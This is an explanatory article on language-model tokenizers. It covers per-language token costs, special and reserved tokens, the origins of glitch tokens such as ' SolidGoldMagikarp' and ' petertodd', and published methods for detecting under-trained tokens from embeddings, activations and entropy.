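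Somide calculates the cost of a customer service assistant that handles a million queries a month. With o200k and the prices Somide lists for GPT-5, it costs about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The Amharic figure is probably somewhat too high, because Somide assumes that a text has as many words in Amharic as in English. With Gemma 4, the Amharic cost falls to $49,500. The better vocabulary cuts the cost to about a third, and the rest of the saving comes from a lower price per token.

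*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an even higher estimate for training, with twice as many tokens requiring four times the cost and time. That is closer to an upper limit, because although the work of comparing every token with every other grows with the square of the length, much of the remaining work grows only in proportion to it.

### Does good coverage make a model better at a language?

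Lundin and colleagues tested ten models on exam questions in 16 African languages. Accuracy was lower in languages that needed more tokens per word, for every model and in all five subjects. But a language with little text in the tokenizer corpus usually has little in the pretraining corpus too, so the lower accuracy may come from a lack of pretraining text rather than from the tokenizer splitting words into small pieces.

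To separate the two causes, one has to change the tokenizer and keep the training data the same. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) did this by training 54 models of 1.27 billion parameters, each with a different tokenizer, on the same mixture of 31 languages, code and mathematics. They measured how well each model predicted new text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The measure divides by bytes, not tokens, so a tokenizer can't improve its score just by splitting text differently.

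The choice of tokenizer made a measurable difference in all 31 languages, and the results varied more in languages with less training data (a rank correlation of −0.52). No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 were best for at least one. The team also trained tokenizers on English alone, on 6 languages, on 21 and on all 31. In every language tested, predictions were worse when the tokenizer corpus left that language out. The harm tended to be greater for languages with less training data, but that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

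Coverage does affect ability, but when Meister and colleagues gave the smaller languages a larger share of the tokenizer corpus without changing the model's training data, predictions in those languages got worse. They worsened more when the model was trained on the same text repeatedly. One plausible reason is that a larger share produces longer and rarer tokens, and when there is little training text in the language, each token appears too few times for the model to learn it well. Having many tokens for a small language may therefore be a disadvantage if the developer did not collect enough text to train them.

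The team fixed the number of training tokens, so a model whose tokenizer compresses text better was trained on somewhat more text. Part of the measured effect may come from that difference.

Differences between tokenizers were also small compared with differences between languages, which accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variation in the scores. That percentage exaggerates the contrast, because scripts differ in how many bytes they use per letter. Still, an outsider can't tell how well a model writes Ukrainian just from knowing that its vocabulary covers Ukrainian well. Meister and colleagues used nine measurements of tokenizers to predict which of two would give the better model, and were right in 89 per cent of cases, but the two models were otherwise identical. Commercial models also differ in size, data and training.

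OpenAI's tests show that a better model can partly overcome a poor vocabulary. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same vocabulary, which splits Bengali into several times as many tokens as English. For the GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI translated a large set of exam questions into other languages. GPT-4 answered about 73 per cent correctly in Bengali, while GPT-3.5 answered about 70 per cent correctly in English. GPT-4 still did much better in English, at 85.5 per cent.

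Training a model to reason before it answers can also narrow such gaps without changing the vocabulary. Lundin and colleagues found that reasoning models scored 8 to 12 points higher than other models on African languages. On questions about global facts, the gap between English and these languages shrank from about 25 points to between 12 and 14. An auditor therefore has to test a model in a language to know whether it serves that language's speakers.

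### What special tokens show about functions

Special tokens give more direct evidence of a developer's plans, because developers add them deliberately. OpenAI's tiktoken code lists five for GPT-4's vocabulary. One marks the end of a document and another the end of a prompt. The other three are for filling in missing code.

To train a model for this task, a developer cuts a program into a beginning, a middle and an end, puts the middle last, and adds a marker before each piece. For example, a three-line function might name its input, calculate an area and return the result. The model reads the first line, then the third, and learns to write the second. A code editor can later send the text before and after the cursor in the same arrangement, and the model writes what belongs in between. Ordinary conversation doesn't need these markers, so they are good evidence that OpenAI had this task in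 mind. OpenAI had already published the technique in 2022, so the markers did not reveal a secret.

The format of gpt-oss, from August 2025, is more elaborate. Its special tokens mark the start and end of a message, a request to use an outside tool such as a web browser, and the "channel" a message belongs to. Of the three channels, one is for reasoning, one is mainly for tool calls and one is for the final answer. Their names are ordinary words that follow the channel marker, so an outsider could tell from the vocabulary alone that the model sorts its messages into channels, but not that one of them holds its reasoning.

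When OpenAI published o200k with GPT-4o in May 2024, it listed only two special tokens, with the IDs 199,999 and 200,018. It did not explain the 18 unlisted IDs between them. The gap suggested that OpenAI was withholding something or leaving room for it, but the file did not show what. Fifteen months later, OpenAI published the gpt-oss format, whose markers use seven of those IDs. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4o already used them in the same way.

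### Reserved tokens and early clues

Many developers openly leave room for later additions by including reserved tokens that have no function yet. Adding a token to a finished model means enlarging its embedding table, so spare rows are convenient. These tokens are usually just numbered, so you can't tell from their names what the developer will use them for.

| Vocabulary | Visible at release | Later use |
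|---|---|---|
| Gemma (February 2024) | 99 unused tokens | CodeGemma used four of them, three for filling in code and one to separate files |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | 256 special tokens, most of them reserved | Llama 3.1 used one to mark code that the model wants to run |
| o200k (May 2024) | A gap of 18 numbers | gpt-oss used seven of them for its message format |

Reserved tokens don't limit what a developer can add. When Meta added image input to Llama 3.2, it gave the image marker a new number after the end of the old vocabulary, although most of the reserved tokens were still free.

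A token with a descriptive name can reveal a function before the developer announces it. On 19 August 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek uploaded the weights of DeepSeek-V3.1 without a description. Users compared its vocabulary with that of the previous version, V3, and found four newly named tokens, a pair to mark the start and end of reasoning and a pair to mark a search. DeepSeek had until then offered reasoning in a separate model, R1, so some users concluded that V3.1 combined the functions of V3 and R1. Two days later DeepSeek confirmed that V3.1 could answer with or without reasoning, and documented a format for search. Users had this clue early only because DeepSeek released the files before the announcement.

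### Why a token does not prove an ability

A special token shows that a developer provided for a format, but not that a particular model learned it, because developers often use one vocabulary for a whole family of models. All the Gemma 3 models released in March 2025 have tokens that mark the start and end of an image, but the smallest, with a billion parameters, accepts only text. The base version of Llama 3, which Meta had not yet trained for conversation, has the markers for chat messages in its vocabulary, but their embeddings show almost no sign of training.

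A missing token is also weak evidence that a model lacks a function. GPT-4o accepts images and sound, but neither of the special tokens OpenAI listed for it relates to them. The published list may be incomplete, and a model may not need such tokens. A separate program can turn an image into rows of numbers that enter the model in place of token embeddings, without passing through the tokenizer. Developers can also mark functions with ordinary text, such as a word in angle brackets, which the tokenizer splits like any other string.

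With an open-weights model, anyone can test whether a function works. For code completion, an investigator could remove one line from each of several hundred short programs, present the rest with the three markers, and count how often the completed program runs correctly. Repeating the test with three reserved tokens in place of the markers would show how much the success depends on them, since a capable model may infer the task from the code around the gap. This test is rarely possible with a closed model because most providers block special tokens in customers' messages, partly to prevent misuse.

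## Why do some tokens make a model misbehave?

Most providers stop customers from sending special tokens, but anyone can type an ordinary one, and a few ordinary tokens make a model fail at tasks as simple as repeating a word. In early 2023, ChatGPT answered "distribute" when users asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared. These glitch tokens usually arise because a string was frequent in the tokenizer corpus but rare in the pretraining corpus. Some have other origins, and at least one behaved in ways that a lack of training doesn't obviously explain.

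### How researchers found the first glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across these tokens while sorting the embeddings of GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, into clusters of related tokens. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. The same odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", even though they were unrelated to the other tokens in the clusters. Many of them were among the tokens closest to the average of all the embeddings.

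The pair learned little from web searches, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings and found that it could not repeat them. They then tested the whole vocabulary by asking a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. A program discarded the tokens that GPT-3 repeated correctly, which left a few thousand. The pair gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, compared its copies with the originals, and found 374 problem tokens. About 241 were pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The other 133 or so caused stranger failures.

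GPT-3 sometimes replied that it couldn't hear the user, or gave an unrelated word. It answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk" and spelled out "oreAndOnline" as N-E-S-T-A-R-D. It often named a different glitch token instead. The answers could also change between attempts at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token and should give the same answer each time. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several tokens were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model picked.

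### Where the strings came from

" SolidGoldMagikarp" is the username of a Reddit member who posted in r/counting, a forum where people count upwards, one number per post. A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traced five more tokens or groups of tokens to members of the same forum, including " TheNitromeFan", " Adinida" and " davidjl". The token " davidjl" is short for davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts there, according to Willison (2023). Reddit prints the author's name beside every post, which is probably why these usernames appeared often enough to get their own tokens.

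Other strings came from text that isn't prose. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "quickShipAvailable" come from the code of online shops. "ForgeModLoader" appears in log files from the game Minecraft, and ten tokens come from another game, Kerbal Space Program. Strings of "ÃÂ" probably come from text stored in one encoding and read in another. BPE kept joining each of these strings to a copy of itself, which produced tokens of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters.

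Another group of tokens comes from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. It includes the character names " Leilan" and " Skydragon", as well as three nested tokens from the Japanese for "thirty-one", which apparently come from an in-game promotion for an ice-cream chain. " petertodd" and " gmaxwell" are the usernames of two Bitcoin developers. The origin of "?????-?????-" remained unknown.

### Why the model can't use the token

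If the developer in the toy example leaves the forum out of the pretraining corpus after "zq" has become a token, the embedding of "zq" in most models learns nothing from the text. When a user types "zq", the model then receives numbers it has never learned to use.

The model also learns not to write the token. At each step of training, it gives every token a score, which it converts into the probability that the token comes next. Training then pushes up the score of the token that does come next, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and pushes down every other token's score in proportion to its own probability. Since "zq" never comes next, training only pushes its score down. As a reader explained in a comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a model therefore has to recognise an input it never learned and produce an output it learned to avoid in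 order to repeat a glitch token.

GPT-J's embeddings support the first half of this account. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, never uses 13 of the 256 byte values, but GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for each of them anyway. These tokens cannot appear in valid text, so they show what an untrained embedding looks like. All 13 are in Rumbelow and Watkins's list of the 50 tokens closest to the average embedding, at distances of 0.0626 to 0.0640. Most tokens are at a distance of about 1, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" is at 0.0628, so GPT-J had evidently learned no more about the username than about bytes that never occur.

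Glitch tokens are not always close to the average embedding. According to *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, those of the largest GPT-2 model tend to be as far from the average as possible. GPT-2 uses one table for both reading and writing tokens, so when training lowers a token's score, it also moves the token's embedding. This can't fully explain the distance, because the smallest GPT-2 model also has a shared table, and its glitch tokens are close to the average.

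Researchers can also test the same name with different tokens. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked a later version of GPT-3 about Nitrome, a game studio. The model described the studio correctly when the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", but talked about curry when the question contained "TheNitrome", which is a single token. The model had learned about the studio but could not retrieve that knowledge through the single token.

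ChatGPT underwent a similar change on about 14 February 2023, when it became able to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". In *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), Watkins concluded that OpenAI had more likely switched ChatGPT to its newer vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which splits the username into ordinary pieces, than fixed the fault in response to the publicity, as many people assumed. The switch did not remove every fault. Willison reported that GPT-4 was still misreading " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL" in June 2023.

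A token can evidently cause faults through narrow training as well as through a lack of training. Lack of training explains GPT-2's faults less well than GPT-3's, because GPT-2 had apparently seen some of the source text. *An examination of GPT-2's boring yet effective glitch* shows GPT-2 answering a glitch token with scraps of text from Puzzle & Dragons. The model seems to have learned the token in only one kind of context, and it continued that context whatever the user asked. Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for the Chinese spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

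### Fragments, unused bytes and configuration errors

Glitch tokens can arise even if the developer trains the tokenizer and the model on the same text. Longer tokens can replace a shorter one in most of the places it occurred, as happened to "ca" in the toy corpus. GPT-2's token " practition" has the ID 17,629. Later merges produced " practitioners" (24,068) and " practitioner" (32,110), which replaced it nearly everywhere. In OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, " practition" appears as a separate token only 13 times, mostly because of misspellings and line breaks.

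The token IDs can reveal such fragments. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090, so BPE made the second token immediately after the first. This suggests that " TheNitrome" hardly ever occurred without "Fan" after it. Once the longer token existed, the shorter one would rarely have appeared in the model's training data, even if that data included every page of the counting forum.

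Fragments like "ysics" cause milder problems. They still appear at the end of rarer words, such as "biophysics", so the model learns what they mean. But they almost never appear alone, so when a user asks for the fragment, the model gives the whole word. More training data can help with fragments, because one that occurs 13 times in a corpus might occur thousands of times in a corpus a thousand times larger. More data can't help with the 13 unused byte values, which are in the vocabulary only because the tokenizer starts from all 256 bytes.

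Developers can also create unusable tokens when they configure the tokenizer. If a developer copies a vocabulary that contains "2024" but adds a rule that splits numbers into single digits, the tokenizer will never produce "2024" as one token, so the model can't learn it. Developers also add unusable tokens on purpose, as padding. GPT-J's developers added 143 dummy tokens to bring its vocabulary to 50,400, a number that is easier to divide. Typing the text of an unusable token doesn't normally trigger a fault, because the tokenizer never turns that text into the token's ID, but someone who runs an open model can still feed it the ID directly.

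### How common are glitch tokens?

Li and colleagues made the first systematic classification of glitch tokens. They tested seven models with three vocabularies, 182,517 tokens in all, and asked each model to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895. Three of the researchers then sorted these into five types by their form. The table gives the percentage of each model's glitch tokens that belong to each type.

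| Type of token | Example | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words run together | ByPrimaryKey | 8.0 | 2.9 | 20.0 |
| Other strings of letters | davidjl | 26.1 | 6.3 | 27.4 |
| No letters at all | `]!=` | 36.4 | 47.6 | 5.0 |
| Letters mixed with symbols | `\GeneratedValue` | 16.9 | 34.8 | 1.9 |
| Characters outside basic English text | réalis | 12.6 | 8.4 | 45.6 |

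More than 80 per cent of GPT-4's glitch tokens contain symbols, many of them from computer code. This fits the large share of code in the tokenizer corpus that GPT-4 inherited from GPT-3.5. Many of Llama 2's glitch tokens are pieces of European words with accents.

The team also sorted the models' wrong answers into five symptoms: spelling mistakes, refusals, unrelated answers, repetition of the question, and random characters. When the models had to repeat a token, random characters were the most common symptom, making up 72 per cent of GPT-4's failures and 30 per cent of Llama 2 7B's. Spelling mistakes were more common in the spelling task. Replies to glitch tokens were also longer, averaging 199 tokens, compared with 59 for replies to normal tokens.

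The figure of 7,895 is much too high as a count of under-trained tokens. Models often misspell words they otherwise understand, or miscount the letters in them, because they process tokens rather than letters. Li and colleagues' examples include "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled, and the common German word "wurden", which Llama 2 13B repeated as "werden". Another example is an English slur that GPT-4 declined to repeat, probably because of its safety training.

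Two of the team's other findings also suggest that many glitch tokens are not under-trained. More than 2 per cent of the tokens in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations were on the lists of glitch tokens. The models almost certainly saw tokens that common during training. And the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which have the same vocabulary and training data, shared only about a third of their glitch tokens. If a lack of training were the main cause, the two lists should have been nearly the same. Many of these failures must depend on the model's ability or on the wording of the test. Researchers who want to count under-trained tokens therefore look at the model's internal numbers first, and use prompts only to confirm what they find.

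### Why did " petertodd" produce villains?

GPT-3's answers about " petertodd" had a dark theme, even though a model that receives meaningless numbers might give meaningless answers. Watkins (2023), in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, asked one version of GPT-3 which character from various stories was closest to " petertodd", 250 times for each story. The most frequent answers included Satan for the Bible (75 times), Voldemort for Harry Potter (89) and the Master for *Doctor Who* (151). Poems about the token focused on tyranny, decay and the end of the world.

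The prompts themselves could have encouraged dramatic answers, so comparisons with other strings are more informative. When Watkins asked a different GPT-3 version what would happen if " petertodd" steered human civilisation, almost 60 per cent of the answers mentioned AI or algorithms. Only about 4 per cent did so for " petertogg", an invented name, and the same was true for " gmaxwell", the glitch token named after the other Bitcoin developer. The association with AI therefore came from the token and not only from the question.

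Partial training explains some of this behaviour. A few appearances in the training text can give an under-trained token's embedding a vague meaning. Many answers about " petertodd" mentioned cryptocurrency, and answers about " gmaxwell" often did too, which is correct for both men. Neither " petertodd" nor " Leilan" is among the 50 tokens closest to GPT-J's average embedding, so GPT-J, at least, had probably learned something about them. But partial training on text about Bitcoin can't easily explain the answers about villains or AI, because " gmaxwell" should then have produced similar answers about AI.

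Another reader suggested a connection with cryptographic hashes, the long random-looking strings that often appear near the names of Bitcoin developers. A model can't predict these strings, so it might associate the name with disorder, which was a frequent theme. The evidence is little more than web searches that show the names and hashes together.

A third explanation does not depend on the model having trained on the token. The model processes any set of numbers in the embedding's place as if it meant something, so an embedding that has hardly moved from its starting point can still lie in a direction the model associates with, for example, antagonists. Watkins's later experiments on GPT-J, described in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, support this explanation. He gave the model artificial embeddings that belonged to no token and asked for a definition. The answer was "a person who is not a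 member of a group" everywhere within a distance of 0.5 from the average embedding. A consistent answer is therefore not evidence that the model learned anything about the token.

Selection probably made " petertodd" look more mysterious than it was. Watkins tried many prompts on more than a hundred glitch tokens, so it isn't surprising that one seemed to have a personality. The theme also depended on the model. A version of GPT-3 with more training in following instructions tended towards the priest Melchizedek rather than Satan. When Watkins asked it 2,000 times for a poem about " petertodd", 52 per cent of the poems mentioned " Leilan" and only twelve mentioned " petertodd". If under-trained tokens have similar embeddings, the model may confuse one with another. That would explain the substitution, but not why Watkins never saw the model replace another glitch token with " petertodd".

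In *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J*, Watkins (2024) looked for the same themes in three models smaller than GPT-3, with weaker results. The main prompt asked what the two "archetypes" represent "respectively", which invites a contrast, and Watkins had three chatbots summarise the answers. For the smallest GPT-2 model, one chatbot described " petertodd" as a ruler and " Leilan" as a supportive figure, while another associated " Leilan" with rulers and " petertodd" with disruption.

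The most likely explanation combines the first and third accounts: the token received a little training on cryptocurrency text, and the otherwise accidental direction of its embedding led the model to write about villains. Giving GPT-3 artificial embeddings close to that of " petertodd" would have tested this. If those embeddings had produced the same villains, the token's few appearances in the training text could not have been the cause. But OpenAI never released GPT-3's embeddings, and it retired the models in January 2024.

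### Do newer models still have glitch tokens?

New glitch tokens appeared in models released long after the discovery. Willison (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-V3 and R1, two Chinese models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Each model had to repeat a string and write nothing else. When given " Nameeee", the models mistook it for an emoji or a mathematical expression. R1 was trained to reason before answering, so such training alone does not fix the problem.

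Even GPT-5 fails to recognise some of the Chinese spam tokens in o200k. The fragment " practition" is also in that vocabulary, but GPT-4o was trained on so much more data than GPT-2 that the fragment may well have appeared often enough for the model to use it normally.

There is less public evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Anthropic's vocabularies are private, so outsiders can't simply test every token, but they could start with the lists reconstructed from token counts. The causes of the misbehavior remain, since developers still reuse old vocabularies and filter their data after building the tokenizer, and BPE still leaves fragments in the vocabulary.

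## How are under-trained tokens found?

A researcher could ask a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary and record the failures, as Rumbelow and Watkins did with GPT-3. But this takes many prompts, and a model can fail on a token that was common in its training data. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two open models could repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Llama 3.1 failed at least one of the three tasks on 17 per cent of its tokens, and Qwen3.8 on 12 per cent. Most of these tokens can't be under-trained, because no developer would waste so much of a vocabulary. In open-weights models, the embeddings are a better starting point.

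### From the whole vocabulary to a short list

The standard procedure comes from *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024). Their program first checks whether the tokenizer can produce each token from text, by converting the token's ID into text and tokenizing that text again. If the result is a different ID or several IDs, no user can trigger the token by typing it. This happens with a token like "2024" when the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. The program sets such tokens aside, along with special tokens and tokens that hold only part of a character.

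It then ranks the remaining tokens by a score calculated from the model's weights. Many models have an input table for reading tokens and an output table for choosing the next one, each with a row for every token. For these models, the score is the length of the token's row in the input table, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Tokens with the shortest rows are the most likely to be under-trained. Other models use a single table for both purposes, and their score measures how closely a token's row points in the same direction as the rows of tokens known to be unused.

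Finally, the program prompts the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens, and flags any that the model repeats with a probability below 1 per cent. The threshold is strict, because a model normally repeats a familiar token with a probability close to 100 per cent.

### Why unused tokens stand out

The length of an input row is informative because of weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. Each step multiplies a row by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and λ is the strength of the decay. If a token never appears in the text, nothing else changes its row in a separate input table. A row that starts with length L₀ therefore has this length after T steps:

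L = L₀ (1 − ηλ)ᵀ

With a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the row shrinks to 5 per cent of its original length. Decay acts on the row for " the" at the same rate, but " the" is in almost every batch, so training keeps rebuilding its row.

The signal depends on how the developer trained the model. Some developers exempt embeddings from weight decay, so an unused token's row keeps its starting length. Land and Bartolo note GPT-NeoX and the first version of OLMo as exceptions to the usual pattern.

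In a model with a single table, such as GPT-2, training keeps changing the rows of unused tokens to lower their scores. A token's score is the product of its row and h, the list of numbers the model has calculated from the text so far, so training moves the row slightly in the direction opposite to h. Training moves the rows of all unused tokens this way on the same text, so they end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

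The program therefore averages the rows of some tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference row ū. For a token t with row uₜ, it calculates the cosine distance:

d(t) = 1 − (uₜ · ū) / (‖uₜ‖ ‖ū‖)

The distance is 0 if the two rows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose each row has only two numbers. If two reserved tokens have the rows (−1, 3) and (−3, 1), the reference row is (−2, 2). If the forum username "zq" has the row (−4, 3) and "cat" has (3, 4), their distances from the reference row are 0.01 and 0.86. Both rows have a length of 5, so length alone would not separate the username from the ordinary word.

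An investigator can usually find suitable reference tokens. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of three code models, used CodeGemma's reserved tokens, the spare rows beyond the end of Qwen 2.5 Coder's vocabulary, and a documented set of unused tokens in StarCoder2. Most of the under-trained tokens in the first two models were words or characters in non-Latin scripts. In StarCoder2, 44 per cent were variable names or parts of them. The paper attributes this to large code repositories, which repeat their own variable names often enough for BPE to turn them into tokens.

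Someone who trains a model can also add the reference tokens themselves. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on a tokenizer for Indian languages, added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data and looked for the tokens whose rows were nearest to theirs. It compared two small models whose vocabularies differed only in the last tenth. Far more tokens were close to the dummies when that tenth held ordinary pieces of words than when it held sequences of several words.

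### How many does the short list miss?

Land and Bartolo's method tests only the top 2 per cent of ranked tokens, so they checked what it misses by testing every token in OLMo, an open model with public training data. OLMo failed to repeat 175 of the 993 tokens on the short list (a table in the paper gives 178) and 191 of all 49,575 tokens.

Testing only the short list therefore found about 92 per cent of the failures with a fiftieth of the prompts. More than one in six tokens on the list failed, compared with about one in 3,000 of the others. Most tokens on the list passed, so a suspicious embedding alone does not show that a token is faulty.

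Land and Bartolo checked their scores against OLMo's training data, because a model's failure to repeat a token does not prove that it rarely saw the token in training. They counted how often each token occurred in the data and found that their scores followed these counts closely, for common tokens as well as rare ones.

The procedure typically confirmed between 0.1 and 1 per cent of each tested model's vocabulary as under-trained. For a vocabulary the size of o200k, that would be 200 to 2,000 tokens. The percentages in Tang and colleagues' study are more than ten times higher because they include every failure at spelling or counting letters, whatever its cause.

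### Clusters, activations and gradients

Three other tools look for glitch tokens in general, whether or not a lack of training caused the fault. The first is GlitchHunter, which Li and colleagues built after noticing that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the network into clusters. It then tests a twentieth of the tokens in each cluster, keeps the clusters where it finds glitch tokens, and repeats the process on those until the set of remaining tokens stops shrinking. The search took less than a quarter of the time needed to test every token.

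*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for glitch tokens using the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer. The tool prompts the model to repeat a random tenth of the vocabulary and records the activations for each token. In Llama 2, the activations for glitch tokens and normal tokens differed most in the later layers. The tool compresses the activations to 75 numbers per token and trains a classifier on them. It then runs the classifier on the rest of the vocabulary and checks each suspected glitch token with the repetition test.

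GlitchMiner, by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, searches for tokens that leave the model uncertain what to write when it has to repeat them. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H(t) = −Σᵥ P(v) log P(v)

Here P(v) is the probability that the model writes token v next. Entropy is zero if the model is sure of one token, and 0.69 (using the natural logarithm) if it is split evenly between two. Calculating this for every token would be slow, so GlitchMiner starts from one token, t₀, and estimates the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours:

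H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (eₜ − e₀)

The gradient ∇H(t₀) gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest, and eₜ − e₀ is the difference between the two embeddings. The tool tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and repeats. The estimate is reliable only for similar embeddings, so the search worked much worse when Wu and colleagues let it jump anywhere in the vocabulary.

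In the table, precision is the share of reported tokens that are glitch tokens, and recall is the share of all glitch tokens that the tool reports.

| Method | How it picks tokens | Access needed | Accuracy in its developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Length or direction of embeddings | Weights and output probabilities | Found 175 of 191 failures in OLMo |
| GlitchHunter | Clusters of similar embeddings | Embeddings and answers to prompts | Precision 99.4%, recall 63.2% (8 models) |
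| GlitchProber | Activations | Weights and activations | Precision 100%, recall 64.5% (5 models) |
| GlitchMiner | Entropy and its gradient | Weights, gradients and output probabilities | 612 glitch tokens in the first 1,000 picks (10 models) |

High precision means little for GlitchProber because it confirms candidate tokens with the same kind of test that defines a glitch token, so false positives are unlikely.

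Recall depends on how researchers define a glitch token, and their definitions differ. GlitchProber's developers counted 6,425 glitch tokens in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a fifth of its vocabulary. Li and colleagues' results imply only about 2,300 for the same model. This difference may partly explain why GlitchHunter's recall was 63 per cent in its own developers' tests but 27 per cent in tests by GlitchProber's developers.

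Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner with two of the other methods on the same ten models. Of the first 1,000 tokens each method picked, an average of 612 were glitch tokens for GlitchMiner, 554 for Land and Bartolo's method and 41 for GlitchHunter. The difference between the top two varied by model. On Llama 2, GlitchMiner found 319 glitch tokens and Land and Bartolo's method found 100. On Llama 3.1, Land and Bartolo's method found more, 664 to 568, and on the two Qwen models the results were almost the same.

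Land and Bartolo's method remains the best of the four for learning about training data, because its score measures a trace left by training itself. The others may be better for finding every string that could cause problems in a product.

### Using an open model to pick tokens for GPT-5

All four methods need the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for GPT-5 or Claude. Outsiders can still send prompts, and Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. But without embeddings to narrow the search, an investigator has to guess which tokens to try.

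Lennart Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found a way around this for GPT-5. OpenAI's open-weights gpt-oss models also use o200k, so their embeddings cover the same tokens as GPT-5's. Only the token list is certain to be the same in both, so Finke was relying on their training text being similar enough that a token unusual in one would be unusual in the other.

In one case, Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". GPT-5 answered with a word in Malayalam, an unrelated Indian language, that apparently means "people". It had evidently learned something about the Abkhaz word's meaning, even though it could not repeat the word.

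Finke first measured the length of every input embedding in gpt-oss. About 936 tokens had lengths of around 2, far below the rest. Almost all of them were reserved special tokens or bytes that never occur in valid text. Among tokens with characters outside basic English text, many of the longest embeddings belonged to Chinese spam phrases about gambling and pornography, with lengths of about 195 to 212. The longest English ones, such as " accordingly" and " code", reached about 245. Land and Bartolo's ranking by length would therefore have put the spam phrases among the least suspicious tokens.

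The output table gives the opposite result. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) scored each token of the larger gpt-oss model by the size of its output row, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates along a special set of axes. The average score was 9.95. Reserved tokens scored lowest, at about 0.63, followed by a dense group of Chinese lottery and gambling phrases at 0.87.

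The two results are consistent if the spam phrases were rare in the training data but not absent. Apart from weight decay, an input row changes only when its token appears, so a few appearances can move it far from its starting point, and no other updates move it back. An output row changes at every step, so the few updates that raise its token's probability make little difference among the millions that lower it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on a known number of spam phrases. A reader of Finke's post also objected that many factors affect the length of an embedding, and that the weight decay argument depends on training settings OpenAI may not have disclosed.

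Miyashita's score might be better than input length for finding under-trained tokens in gpt-oss, but it flags too many tokens to be used alone. A cut-off of two standard deviations below the average flags 9,819 tokens in the larger gpt-oss model, or 4.9 per cent of the vocabulary. In Gemma 2, the lowest scores belong mainly to single characters and control codes. Miyashita did not test how many of the flagged tokens make a model misbehave.

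### Did GPT-5 recognise the phrases?

Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked five OpenAI models to translate each one into English and name its language. Each model got each token four times. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, served as a control and always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure for a good model. The table shows how many tokens received each number of correct answers. Finke's published results list 49 tokens rather than 50.

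| Model | All four correct | Two or three | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

All five models recognised two of the tokens every time: the name of a Chinese nationalist website and a phrase for a category of adult films. They all failed every time on eleven others, most of them lottery and gambling phrases.

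Finke concluded that a token must have appeared in a model's training data if the model can define it. This reasoning is sound in principle, because an embedding that training never changed contains no information about the token's meaning, and GPT-5, unlike Claude, can't infer that meaning from smaller pieces.

Lucky guesses could produce some correct answers. Finke accepted Japanese as well as Chinese for the language, because a few tokens could be either. If the scores depended mainly on the language, a model that answered "Chinese" whenever it was unsure would get full marks without recognising any tokens. GPT-5 evidently did not do this, because it got no correct answers for 19 of the tokens. One correct answer out of four is weak evidence that the model recognises a token, but four out of four is hard to explain by chance.

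The investigator must also check that the model received the phrase as a single token. A character added before or after the phrase can change how the tokenizer splits the text, and the model may then recognise the phrase from its pieces. Finke recommends checking the split with OpenAI's public tokenizer.

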